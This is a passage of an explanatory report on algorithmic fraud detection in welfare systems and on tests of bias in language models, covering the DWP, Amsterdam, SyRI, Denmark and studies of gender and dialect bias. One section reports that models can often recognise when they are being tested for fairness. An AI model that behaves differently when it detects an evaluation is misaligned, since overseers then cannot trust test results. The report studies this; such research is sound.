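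The assessment the DWP published in July 2025 covers a year of requests. It gives ratios instead of rates, so a figure of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

| Group | Compared with | Share referred | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
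| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refused the advance. The precision column therefore measures how often staff agreed with the model, which may differ from how often there was fraud. The model also learned from the outcomes of past requests, so if staff have tended to refuse some honest people, the model and its test will both contain that mistake.

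The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were much less likely to be right. The department accepted that for older claimants the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

The result for non-UK nationals is harder to judge. Staff refused about the same proportion of the requests the model referred from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals, so the model treated the two groups alike by the standard of equal precision. Fraud may be more common among requests made in the name of foreign nationals, and the department points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. But since most requests are honest, an honest foreign applicant was about twice as likely as an honest British one to face a check.

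The department treats ratios that move in the same direction as a sign that the model is working well. This is a weak test, because couples passed it with both ratios below 1 even though their precision was only a quarter of that for single claimants. If, say, 30 percent of single claimants' referrals ended in a refusal, only about 7 percent of couples' referrals would, and the other 93 percent would be needless checks.

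People who reported an illness passed in the same way. In these figures, the model referred them about a third as often as others, although Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reports that campaigners have listed reported illness among the model's biases.

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination". It had tested only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people referred had answered its questions about the others. Amnesty International argued, in evidence quoted by Trendall, that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

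Applicants whom the model wrongly refers usually face only a short delay, and the old process was more intrusive because the DWP made every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. But the model's direct benefits are also small. Trendall reports that over three years the model led staff to refuse about 7,000 requests and saved less than £5 million, while the department says its other controls have prevented much more fraud.

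Outsiders cannot examine this model as journalists examined Rotterdam's, because the department withholds the technical details, saying they would help fraudsters. It did show classified material to the IMA, the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK. The IMA said in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor, and it took no further action. This offers some reassurance about direct discrimination. But language acted as a proxy for migrant background in Rotterdam's model, and a model that isn't given nationality can still use other facts that correlate with it. Some explanation of this kind is needed for the 2.27 in the department's own table.

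### What the DWP said in October and November 2026

In October 2026 an MP asked the department how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. A minister replied that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). Four weeks later IBTimes UK reported that the department was testing a model to help pick Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff made all the decisions.

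Both statements can be true, because the department does not treat a review as a fraud investigation. A Targeted Case Review checks whether someone is getting the right amount of Universal Credit. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review may find that the department has paid too little, but may also raise a suspicion of fraud. So a model can lead to a fraud investigation without directly referring anyone for one. The advances model also fits the minister's wording, because it sends requests to staff to check before payment. The minister's carefully worded answer did not tell the MP how often either model is wrong.

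According to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*, officials had earlier told MPs that an AI system for case reviews would learn from past cases. They admitted that the system was biased and said it was at an early stage of learning.

To a claimant, a review can feel like an investigation. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept reviewing after her doctor had warned that she was a suicide risk. Her first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, but a complaints body found that the department had given her wrong advice about service charges, one of the matters under review. Nothing suggests that a model selected her, but training data drawn from cases like hers would include the overpayment and omit the department's wrong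 advice. The department has apologised and told her it will not review her claim again.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam went further than Rotterdam or the DWP in testing for bias before it relied on a model. Its system, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and flagged those to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right about a larger share of them. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age.

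Lighthouse Reports asked for the model and the documents behind it, and the city handed them over at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. The first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently even though it had no information about nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
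|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

All these percentages are high because around half of the applications in the data warranted investigation. In everyday work, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent. The table shows the same conflict as in the invented town. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, yet the flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often right.

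The city decided to equalise the measure in the last row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Non-Dutch applicants did about 30 percent worse than Dutch ones on this measure but about 70 percent worse on the false positive rate, so the city's choice made the problem look smaller. The city's measure divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did warrant investigation and whom the model therefore could not wrongly flag.

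To correct the bias, the city changed the weights of past cases in training. For people with non-Western nationalities, it gave less weight to cases that had warranted investigation and more weight to cases that had not. It did the opposite for people with Western nationalities. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags nearly disappeared. The gap in precision grew, as the formula would predict, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not been checking.

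In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months. The model flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed attention. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants did worse than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the score needed to trigger one, but could not fully explain the reversal, some of which may have been due to chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a 22 percent gap would mean it had wrongly flagged about 98 of 800 women, and a difference of 18 people could easily occur by chance.

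Smart Check's project manager wanted another year to improve the model, but the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model with so much bias. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants, on a system it had hoped would save €2.4 million a year. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than staff.

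### Whether people or random selection would be fairer

Defenders of these models argue that the alternatives are biased too. Amsterdam is one of the few places that tested its caseworkers as well as its model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than foreigners. This was the opposite of the first model's bias and the same as the bias in the pilot. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers. A data scientist who had worked on the project told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that this was also a decision, because the manual process has its own biases.

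He is right that dropping the model did not make selection fair. But the Amsterdam results don't show that the model was better than the caseworkers. In the pilot it was no more accurate, and its mistakes fell on the same groups. The comparison is also rough because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

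A council of benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city opposed Smart Check from early on. One member said they had always known the existing process was discriminatory. The council objected to scoring every applicant when, by its figures, only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and a fairer model would not have resolved that objection.

Random selection avoids bias in choosing whom to check, though officials may still treat people differently during the checks. It also finds few wrongful claims. In the invented town, the model flagged 1,390 people and caught 250 wrongful claims. Checking 1,390 people at random would catch about 70. It would involve checking about 264 honest foreign-language speakers, down from 380, and about 1,056 other honest people, up from 760. To catch 250 wrongful claims at random, the town would have to check 5,000 people, including 950 honest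 foreign-language speakers. So honest foreign-language speakers, whom the model flags unfairly, are better off with random checks only if the town accepts catching far fewer wrongful claims.

An agency that uses a model or caseworkers to choose whom to investigate also has good reason to check some people at random, because this is the best way to learn how common wrongful claims are. Rotterdam knew its rate was about 21 percent, and not the 50 percent in its training data, only because it had made such checks. The DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests that its model scored as low risk, which helps it find what the model misses. Selection by caseworkers needs the same kind of testing. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

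## Documents and experiments on surveillance of people who depend on the state

Means-tested benefits depend on income, so applicants have to disclose theirs. The benefits office may also ask who they live with, what they have saved and whether they have been abroad. Unlike supermarket customers, who can shop elsewhere if they dislike the questions, applicants who refuse to answer have to go without the money. Asylum seekers have even less choice, because only the state can grant asylum.

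In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, Philip Alston (2019), then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, warned that claimants risk having to give up their right to privacy to receive their right to social security. He acknowledged that the point was hardly new, since an American lawyer had described the close control of welfare recipients in the 1960s. But digital records last, so an agency can hold an old inconsistency against someone indefinitely. Robodebt's demands for payslips from years earlier are an example.

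Courts disagree about how much personal data the state may demand in return for help. In 2019 Kenya told everyone over six that they had to register biometric data, such as fingerprints, to use government services. A court ruled that registration had to be voluntary and that benefits could not depend on it, though Alston notes reports that the government still threatened to cut off people who did not register. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld, with some caveats, an identity system that holds the fingerprints and iris scans of more than 1.2 billion people, and called the intrusion on privacy minimal.

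### SyRI in the Netherlands

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch system for finding people to investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. From 2014 the law let municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and the immigration service pool their records for this purpose. The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, health insurance and whether an immigrant had to take an integration course. The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

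The practice predated the law. In 2005, officials in 65 municipalities checked welfare recipients' living arrangements against water companies' consumption figures. Very low water use, for example, might suggest that a claimant lived elsewhere.

A SyRI project had two stages. In the first, the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, linked the records and gave points for each sign of risk, with more points for rarer signs. A single person on social assistance might score points if another record showed her receiving a healthcare allowance for married couples. If a case passed a threshold, the bureau restored the name and sent the file to the ministry. In the second stage, ministry analysts decided whether to issue a risk report, which stayed on a register for up to two years. Officials did not have to tell the person about the report unless she asked.

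The court found no sign that SyRI used self-learning software, though the law did not rule it out. The known parts of the system look like data matching with a points table.

The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". *Report on court hearing in litigation in the Netherlands*, by CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, places these districts in poor parts of four cities. This is strong evidence of unequal surveillance whether or not the scoring was biased, because SyRI could not flag fraudsters in rich suburbs.

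Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, relying on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life if the law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. The last condition requires a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion.

In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation failed the fair balance test. The system could draw on a great deal of data, outsiders could not check its risk indicators or model, and no independent body reviewed a project before it began. The court therefore could not tell whether the intrusion was proportionate, or whether the model was treating poverty or a migrant background as a sign of fraud. It did accept that fraud was a pressing problem and that the government should use new technology against it, and it rejected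 the claim that the state had to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

The court found SyRI's safeguards too weak to rule out discrimination and held that against the state, though it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the Australian government had held missing evidence against the claimant.

*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that the ruling barely addresses automated fraud detection in general. The court struck down the SyRI provisions but left in place the section that lets agencies share data in joint projects. A government that published its risk indicators and had an outsider review each project might be able to run a similar system.

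### Secrecy and the right to a remedy

Alston (2019) argued in *Visit to the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* that the right to contest a decision is "illusory" if people cannot find out that an automated system exists or how it works. Like Elena, a woman flagged by SyRI might never learn that a mismatch had counted against her. If officials cut her benefit, she could dispute on appeal whether she lived alone, but she could not easily contest the decision to investigate her.

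Alston's word "illusory" is too strong for organisations with lawyers, but closer to the truth for a claimant on her own. The groups that sued over SyRI won without seeing the model, because the court treated the secrecy itself as a fault. But it refused their request for an order to disclose the risk models used in two projects.

The Dutch government refused to explain SyRI even to parliament, and the DWP withholds details of its advances model, both on the grounds that disclosure would help fraudsters. This is a good reason to hide the exact threshold for a flag, but a poor reason never to tell people which records prompted an investigation of them, even after it has ended.

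### Denmark's data unit

Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays most Danish benefits, has a data unit that searches public registers for signs of fraud and error. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes how the unit links the records of millions of residents, including claimants' relatives and housemates. The records cover homes, moves, family ties, citizenship, jobs and income. As of 2019, the agency reportedly used about 60 models to pick people for investigation. Besides looking for the "unusual" households mentioned earlier, it scores people's ties to other countries with a tool called Model Abroad and gives priority to groups with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

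Udbetaling Danmark (2024) replied two weeks later in a statement to ministers, accusing Amnesty of knowingly relying on false facts. The agency said its data unit does not use social media, phone location data or information about ethnicity or religion. It uses machine learning but no generative AI, and staff investigate every case before any decision. It denied that this amounted to "social scoring", which EU law bans.

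The agency and Amnesty largely agree on the facts about the most important discrimination issue, the use of citizenship. The agency confirmed that it uses citizenship, which it classes as ordinary rather than sensitive information, while Amnesty calls this use direct discrimination. The agency's denial about social media covers only the data unit, but Amnesty's complaint was about fraud investigations in general, including those by municipalities.

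The agency gave figures for one check, used to find pensioners who have moved abroad and wrongly kept their pension. Software rules out 98 percent of pensioners, and staff can pick cases from the other 2 percent. In 2023 they opened 351 cases. The check led to 36 decisions that year, worth 9.2 million kroner, or about 256,000 kroner each. If those decisions came from the same cases, about nine in ten investigations ended without a decision.

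The agency has to process the data of the 98 percent to rule them out, as it says. Amnesty calls this mass surveillance, while the agency calls it proportionate filtering. Most pensioners will never notice it. The experience can be frightening for the few whom staff investigate. Digital Watch's *Amnesty International raises alarm over AI-driven discrimination in Danish welfare system* reports that people described living "at the end of a gun".

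Amnesty's evidence shows what goes into the models but not how often they wrongly flag each group. The agency released redacted documents and refused to provide the data needed for a fairness test. The evidence of discrimination is therefore weaker than in Rotterdam or Amsterdam, where outsiders saw the models' results. Danish law does not require officials to tell people that an algorithm started the case against them.

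In September 2026, Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) reported on a Danish draft law that would make it easier for authorities to use AI on citizens' data and to support casework. Critics said the draft was too vague about how people would stay in control, and one expert said it invited unlawful practice.

### Bank-account checks in the UK

Before the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, the DWP could ask a bank about a particular claimant it suspected of fraud. The Act lets the DWP require banks to search all accounts that receive certain benefits, starting with Universal Credit, Employment and Support Allowance and Pension Credit. The banks must report accounts that seem to break a rule, such as the £16,000 limit on savings for Universal Credit. They may not pass on details of what people buy.

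This is data matching with fixed rules and needs no AI. Banks disclose much less about each person than SyRI could use, but the check can cover claimants everywhere, not just in a few poor districts. It widens surveillance because the state can now have banks search accounts it previously left alone unless it suspected someone. The power is far more transparent than SyRI was, because Parliament debated it, the rules are public, and the Act provides for an independent reviewer.

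Suppose Elena, the invented cleaner, has £3,000 of her own and is holding £14,000 for her brother, who is about to buy a van. Her bank correctly reports that her account is over the limit, but most of the money is not hers. South Africa's grant system wrongly counted loans and neighbours' money against people in the same way. The government has said that a bank's report is not proof of wrongdoing and that staff will make the decisions. HMRC said much the same about Child Benefit, so the outcome for Elena depends largely on whether the DWP asks her about the money before it stops her payments.

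About 8 million people receive Universal Credit, so if banks wrongly flagged just one honest claimant in 200, roughly 40,000 people would be in Elena's position. Privacy International, a campaign group, has separately asked a UN committee to press the UK over the DWP's existing surveillance, some of it covert.

### Health and benefit records in US immigration enforcement

The US government has searched for migrants to deport using records that people provided to get medical care. In 2025 the federal health department began giving immigration officials access to data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Most migrants without legal status cannot get full Medicaid cover, but the programme can pay for their emergency treatment, which leaves a record with an address.

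A group of states sued, and in August 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, temporarily stopped immigration officials from using those states' data. In December he let the government resume sharing basic details such as addresses, phone numbers and immigration status, because he found the law clearly allowed it. He kept the block on other information, including medical records. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that a mapping tool built by the company Palantir for Immigration and Customs Enforcement used addresses from the health department to help agents decide where to look for people.

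The Department of Agriculture also demanded detailed records of people receiving SNAP food assistance, saying it needed them to check for fraud and error. The states that sued feared that the records would end up with immigration officials too. In October 2025, another federal judge in California temporarily barred the department from enforcing the demand against those states.

The surveillance grew because the government used old information for a new purpose, without patients having to reveal anything more. European data protection law tries to limit such reuse by requiring agencies to collect data for a stated purpose. The American rulings depended mostly on what particular statutes allow, so they protect only some records.

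Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was also using AI to help review student visa holders' social media accounts and find people it considered supporters of Hamas. Many of these students had never claimed a benefit, but like claimants they needed something only the government could give. It is unclear from public accounts whether a language model interpreted the posts or software searched them for names and keywords. In September 2025 Judge William Young, in Boston, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. His ruling concerned punishment for lawful speech, so the objection would apply even if the reviews were perfectly accurate.

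### What generative AI adds

SyRI, the Danish models and the British bank checks mainly use information that fits in a table, such as balances, addresses and dates. Agencies also hold letters, recorded calls and case notes, and can often see people's public posts. Until recently, using this material meant having somebody read or listen to it, so most of it went unused after the case it belonged to.

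Language models make that reading cheap. If an agency has a million letters of 500 words each and a person needs three minutes per letter, reading them all takes 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 30 full-time staff. At an assumed price of $2 per million words, a language model could do it for about $1,000. An agency might well pay that to search old letters for hints of an undeclared partner, even if it would never hire 30 people to do so.

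Suppose Elena once wrote that a friend stays with her when her back is bad. A model searching for undeclared partners could flag that sentence, which a keyword search for "partner" would miss. An official might then ask her to prove that she lives alone. The model could also help her, by finding claimants who mention an illness but have never applied for the extra money it entitles them to.

Experiments show that language models can infer personal traits from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had models guess traits such as age, income, sex and location from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. When one commenter complained of waiting for a "hook turn", the model named Melbourne, which is known for this unusual traffic manoeuvre. Guesses counted as right if they agreed with those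 of people who had studied the profiles by hand, so the test shows that a model can do what a patient human reader does, at a small fraction of the cost.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify the people behind pseudonymous writing, rather than to infer their traits. The models extracted identifying details from the text, searched for likely matches and compared the best candidates. In the most successful test, the system found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of the matches it named were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

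These results may not carry over to benefit claimants. The experiments used people who had written a lot online, while a claimant may have written only two short letters in her second language. The benefits office already knows her name, so the risk is that a model infers something about her health, relationships or origins that she never declared, or links her to an account she thought was anonymous. An error rate of one wrong match in ten may be acceptable in research, but it is too high when an agency uses the matches to accuse people.

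There is much less evidence that agencies do any of this. Udbetaling Danmark says it uses no generative AI, and SyRI predated today's language models. The Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, and councils use AI note-taking tools, but summarising people's words is different from searching them for signs of fraud. The American social media reviews come closest to that kind of search.

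### Whether scraped training data violates privacy by design

Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) objects to how generative AI is trained. Developers train large models on text and images scraped, or copied in bulk, from the internet, including personal information from people who never agreed to its use. Amnesty concludes that products built this way depend on mass invasions of privacy "by design", and it calls for a ban on them. On this view, the violation happens before anyone uses the model, so a benefits office could not undo it by using the model more carefully.

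The briefing covers "standalone" products, such as chatbots and image generators. It excludes automated decision-making systems, which Amnesty has covered elsewhere, and software in which generative AI is only an added feature. It would therefore not cover a note-taking function in a council's existing case software, even if the underlying model had been trained on the same scraped text.

The main objection to Amnesty's argument is that it assumes the scraping it condemns is "unlawful", which critics dispute. Whether scraping is unlawful depends on the country, the data and the safeguards. In December 2024 the EU's data protection regulators said that a developer's "legitimate interests" could sometimes justify training on personal data, if the developer needs the data and people's rights do not outweigh its interests. Amnesty therefore has a serious case against particular developers but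 a weaker one against scraping in general.

Amnesty argues that scraping is a choice, because companies could build smaller, specialised models on properly obtained data. Some could, although developers can also train small models on scraped text. The change would do little for claimants, because a model trained only on text whose authors had agreed could still be used to search Elena's old letters and flag her friend.

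### People who stop claiming

Some people may respond to surveillance by not asking for help. The Hague District Court thought it plausible that people would be less willing to give the government information if they did not trust it to protect their privacy. The court did not measure this effect, and the childcare benefits scandal could also have caused a loss of trust in the Dutch government.

The better evidence is about immigrants in the United States. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, surveyed adults in immigrant families in December 2018, when the government was planning to count the use of more types of benefit against applicants for permanent residence. About one in seven said that they or a relative had avoided a benefit that year for fear of harming a future application. Some lived in households where every immigrant was already a US citizen and so could not have been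 affected by the plan. These people feared what officials would do with a record of their claim, and that fear did not depend on software flagging them.

The survey relied on people's own accounts of their reasons, and it came years before the Medicaid data sharing. Enrolment figures have a different weakness, because some of the people who stop claiming after a new check begins may have been ineligible, and the government would count their leaving as a success. Researchers would have to follow people who still qualify. One way is to compare Medicaid patients across states, because for several months in 2025 the court's order protected patients in some states but not others. But the comparison would understate the effect if frightened patients did not know which states the order covered.

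## Controlled tests of bias in language models

When an agency uses a language model to summarise interviews or care assessments, auditors have no table of risk scores to check. But researchers can run counterfactual tests, as journalists did in Rotterdam, by changing a detail such as the person's gender in the input and comparing the model's summaries.

### How a counterfactual test works

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the idea behind these tests a formal definition. Let A be the protected trait, X the other recorded facts about a person, U the background facts that nobody recorded, and Ŷ the model's output. The model is counterfactually fair to a person with A = a and X = x if, for every output y and every other value a′ that the trait could take:

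P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the chance that the model gives output y for, for example, a woman. The right side is the chance that it would have given the same output if she had been a man with the same background. To calculate the right side, researchers infer what they can about her background from her record, change her gender and anything it affected, and run the model again.

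A test can give a different result if it also changes what the trait causes. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. People of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer's formula doesn't use race, so changing only the race on a customer's form would leave the price the same. The formula still fails the definition, because a customer of that race would have been less likely to drive a red car if they had been of another race.

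Most tests for bias in language models swap a name or pronoun on a form and leave everything else the same. This can detect a model that treats "Mrs Smith" differently from "Mr Smith", but not one that penalises something more common among women, such as part-time work.

Changing only one detail in a set of records can show whether that detail affects a model's outputs, at least within the test. If two sets of records differ only in gender and the model's outputs differ on average, gender caused the difference. Different outputs for a single pair of records prove little, because a language model can give two different answers to the same input.

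Free text is harder to compare than a number such as an insurance premium, because two summaries of one record may differ in wording and length even when gender plays no part. Software that rates the tone of a text can help, though it may have biases of its own. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tried three such tools and dropped one because it gave different scores to care records that were identical apart from gender. The scores from the other two barely correlated, so Rickman also counted how often the summaries used particular words.

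### Gender in London care records

Rickman started with social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, recorded by a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. The study left out records that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. A language model swapped the gender in each remaining record, and Rickman kept the 617 pairs whose two versions matched in length, sentence by sentence. Four models then summarised both versions of each record at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

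Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, while Gemma showed the largest differences of the four. Some of them appear in how often it used particular words:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |

One pair of summaries concerns an 84-year-old who lives alone. Gemma's summary of the male version mentions a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The summary of the female version says: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

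A care manager with 30 summaries and time for five visits would probably see the man before the woman, because his summary describes a gap in care while hers describes a person who is coping. If the manager also used the summaries to set hours of care, the woman might get fewer hours, although the two records describe the same needs.

The differences came mostly from what the model left out. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found that models had added a condition missing from the record in only 18 of about 1.6 million opportunities.

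Gemma's summaries of women also had a more positive tone. A researcher who tested only tone could have concluded that the model favoured women, even though its summaries understated their problems.

The study did not measure care decisions, so it cannot show that any woman received less care. An assessor who visits a woman may notice what the summary left out, though Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect a visit to cancel the effect entirely. The quoted pairs also differ more than the average pair. On average, Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health terms for men than for women, and about 8 percent more mental health terms.

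A difference too small to be statistically significant can still affect an individual. BART's summary for one woman ended with a statement that she continued to make unwise decisions about her care, which was missing from the matching man's summary. A social worker who read it might treat her differently, even though the overall difference in BART's use of "unwise", 12 times for women and 5 times for men, could be chance.

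### Care plans and requests for money

*Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on recommending care instead of summarising a record. The study requested 9,600 nursing plans for a heart patient who had insulted a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip, with 100 plans for each of 96 combinations of age, sex, income, education and home area. Plans for low-income patients were 10 percent less likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Plans for older patients were about a third more likely to cover pain management.

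The researchers call these differences bias, but that label is more convincing for income than for age, because older patients may need more help with pain and a good nurse might also write them a different plan. The study used one invented scenario and a model that was already old when the study was published.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested for bias in a task closer to the work of a benefits office, judging who deserves help. It asked 14 models to assess 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, with names that signalled each claimant's race and gender. When the models rated one appeal at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When the models ranked several appeals together, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than white claimants. Both effects are small, but they show that a test's format can change the direction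 of the bias it finds.

Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several people. When the appeals were identical apart from the names, most models gave everyone the same amount. When the stories differed too, so that the test was less obvious, the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of the $121 may be chance, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group got more, so chance differences in opposite directions didn't cancel out.

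Blame affected the amounts people received far more than race did. People who had lost their income through something like a layoff received $469 more on average than people who had brought the problem on themselves, for example by quitting a job. The second group received $691 more than people with a stigmatised problem such as heavy drinking. People in this last group received $795 more if they said they had started treatment or taken a similar step.

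In surveys, the public judges welfare claimants in much the same way. But where eligibility for a benefit doesn't depend on whose fault the need is, a model that takes blame into account is adding a condition. This would favour claimants who know which parts of their story to stress. However, Lukk based the appeals on charity fundraising pages, and a model given a benefit's actual rules might behave differently.

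### Tests that found little or no bias

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether Lukk's reversal also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the applicant's name. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups.

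This is good evidence that those models have no large name-based gaps on those tasks, but weaker evidence about small gaps. The hiring tests were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk reported, but the lending and triage tests were not. The study used only 12 basic applications in each field.

The order in which applicants were listed affected their ranking at least as much as race or gender did. The applicant listed first gained about 0.11 places. An agency that used a model to rank claims could therefore give some people an advantage just by the order in which it entered their claims.

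Models can also often detect when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what an obvious test had been for, 89 percent of the answers mentioned fairness or bias, compared with 2 percent for a disguised test. Lukk suggests that models may split money equally because they detect such tests. But Vohra and Ravikiran's models also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a simpler explanation may be that models treat otherwise identical applications equally. Real claimants almost never submit identical applications, so the disguised tests are a better guide to how a model would treat them.

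Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and counted 22 that found bias. This count seems too high, because their table lists three that found no significant bias: one on gender in recognising emotions, one on race in writing about healthcare and one on race in diagnosis. The reviewers also warn that journals publish fewer studies with negative results. And the count does not measure how often a model's answers are biased or how much harm the bias would do.

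### Dialect

An agency worried about bias can delete names before a model reads a file, which is safer than telling the model to ignore them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that instructions to disregard race or gender failed to remove bias and sometimes made it worse. Letting the model consult a copy of itself that had not seen those details led to fairer decisions. But deleting names does not hide a person's dialect, which an agency can remove only by rewriting her words.

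Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested models up to GPT-4 for dialect bias. They paired posts in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", with versions in standard American English. They then asked the models about each text's writer, without mentioning race. The models linked African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs.

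In imaginary criminal trials where a short text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of standard English. Training with human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, improved what the models wrote about African Americans when race was mentioned, but had no clear effect on the prejudice against the dialect. A developer who tested only for open racism could therefore have missed this prejudice.

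Later studies found similar patterns. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that nearly all the models tested, including GPT-5 Mini, associated dialect speakers with being uneducated. Larger models in the same family generally showed stronger bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between African American English and standard English grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. Further training on matched pairs reduced the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but helped less consistently when they rated the two versions side by side.

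*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) studied hypothetical housing decisions using ten models that anyone can download. It measured how likely each model was to describe a speaker with words such as "reliable" or "shady". On average, the models linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than they did standard American English. They treated formal Nigerian English more favourably than Pidgin, so prejudice against Nigerians cannot be the whole explanation.

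The average effects in the housing study were small, and only modestly larger than those from a meaningless change, such as whether the speaker liked red or blue. Pidgin also made both words in some pairs of opposites more likely, including "loud" and "quiet", which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The study measured word probabilities, while a housing office would use a model's written answer.

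Dialect therefore remains a more serious concern than names, but the evidence comes mostly from older or smaller models than those Vohra and Ravikiran tested. A fair comparison would test names and dialect on the same current models with the same applications.

### Users with less education or weaker English

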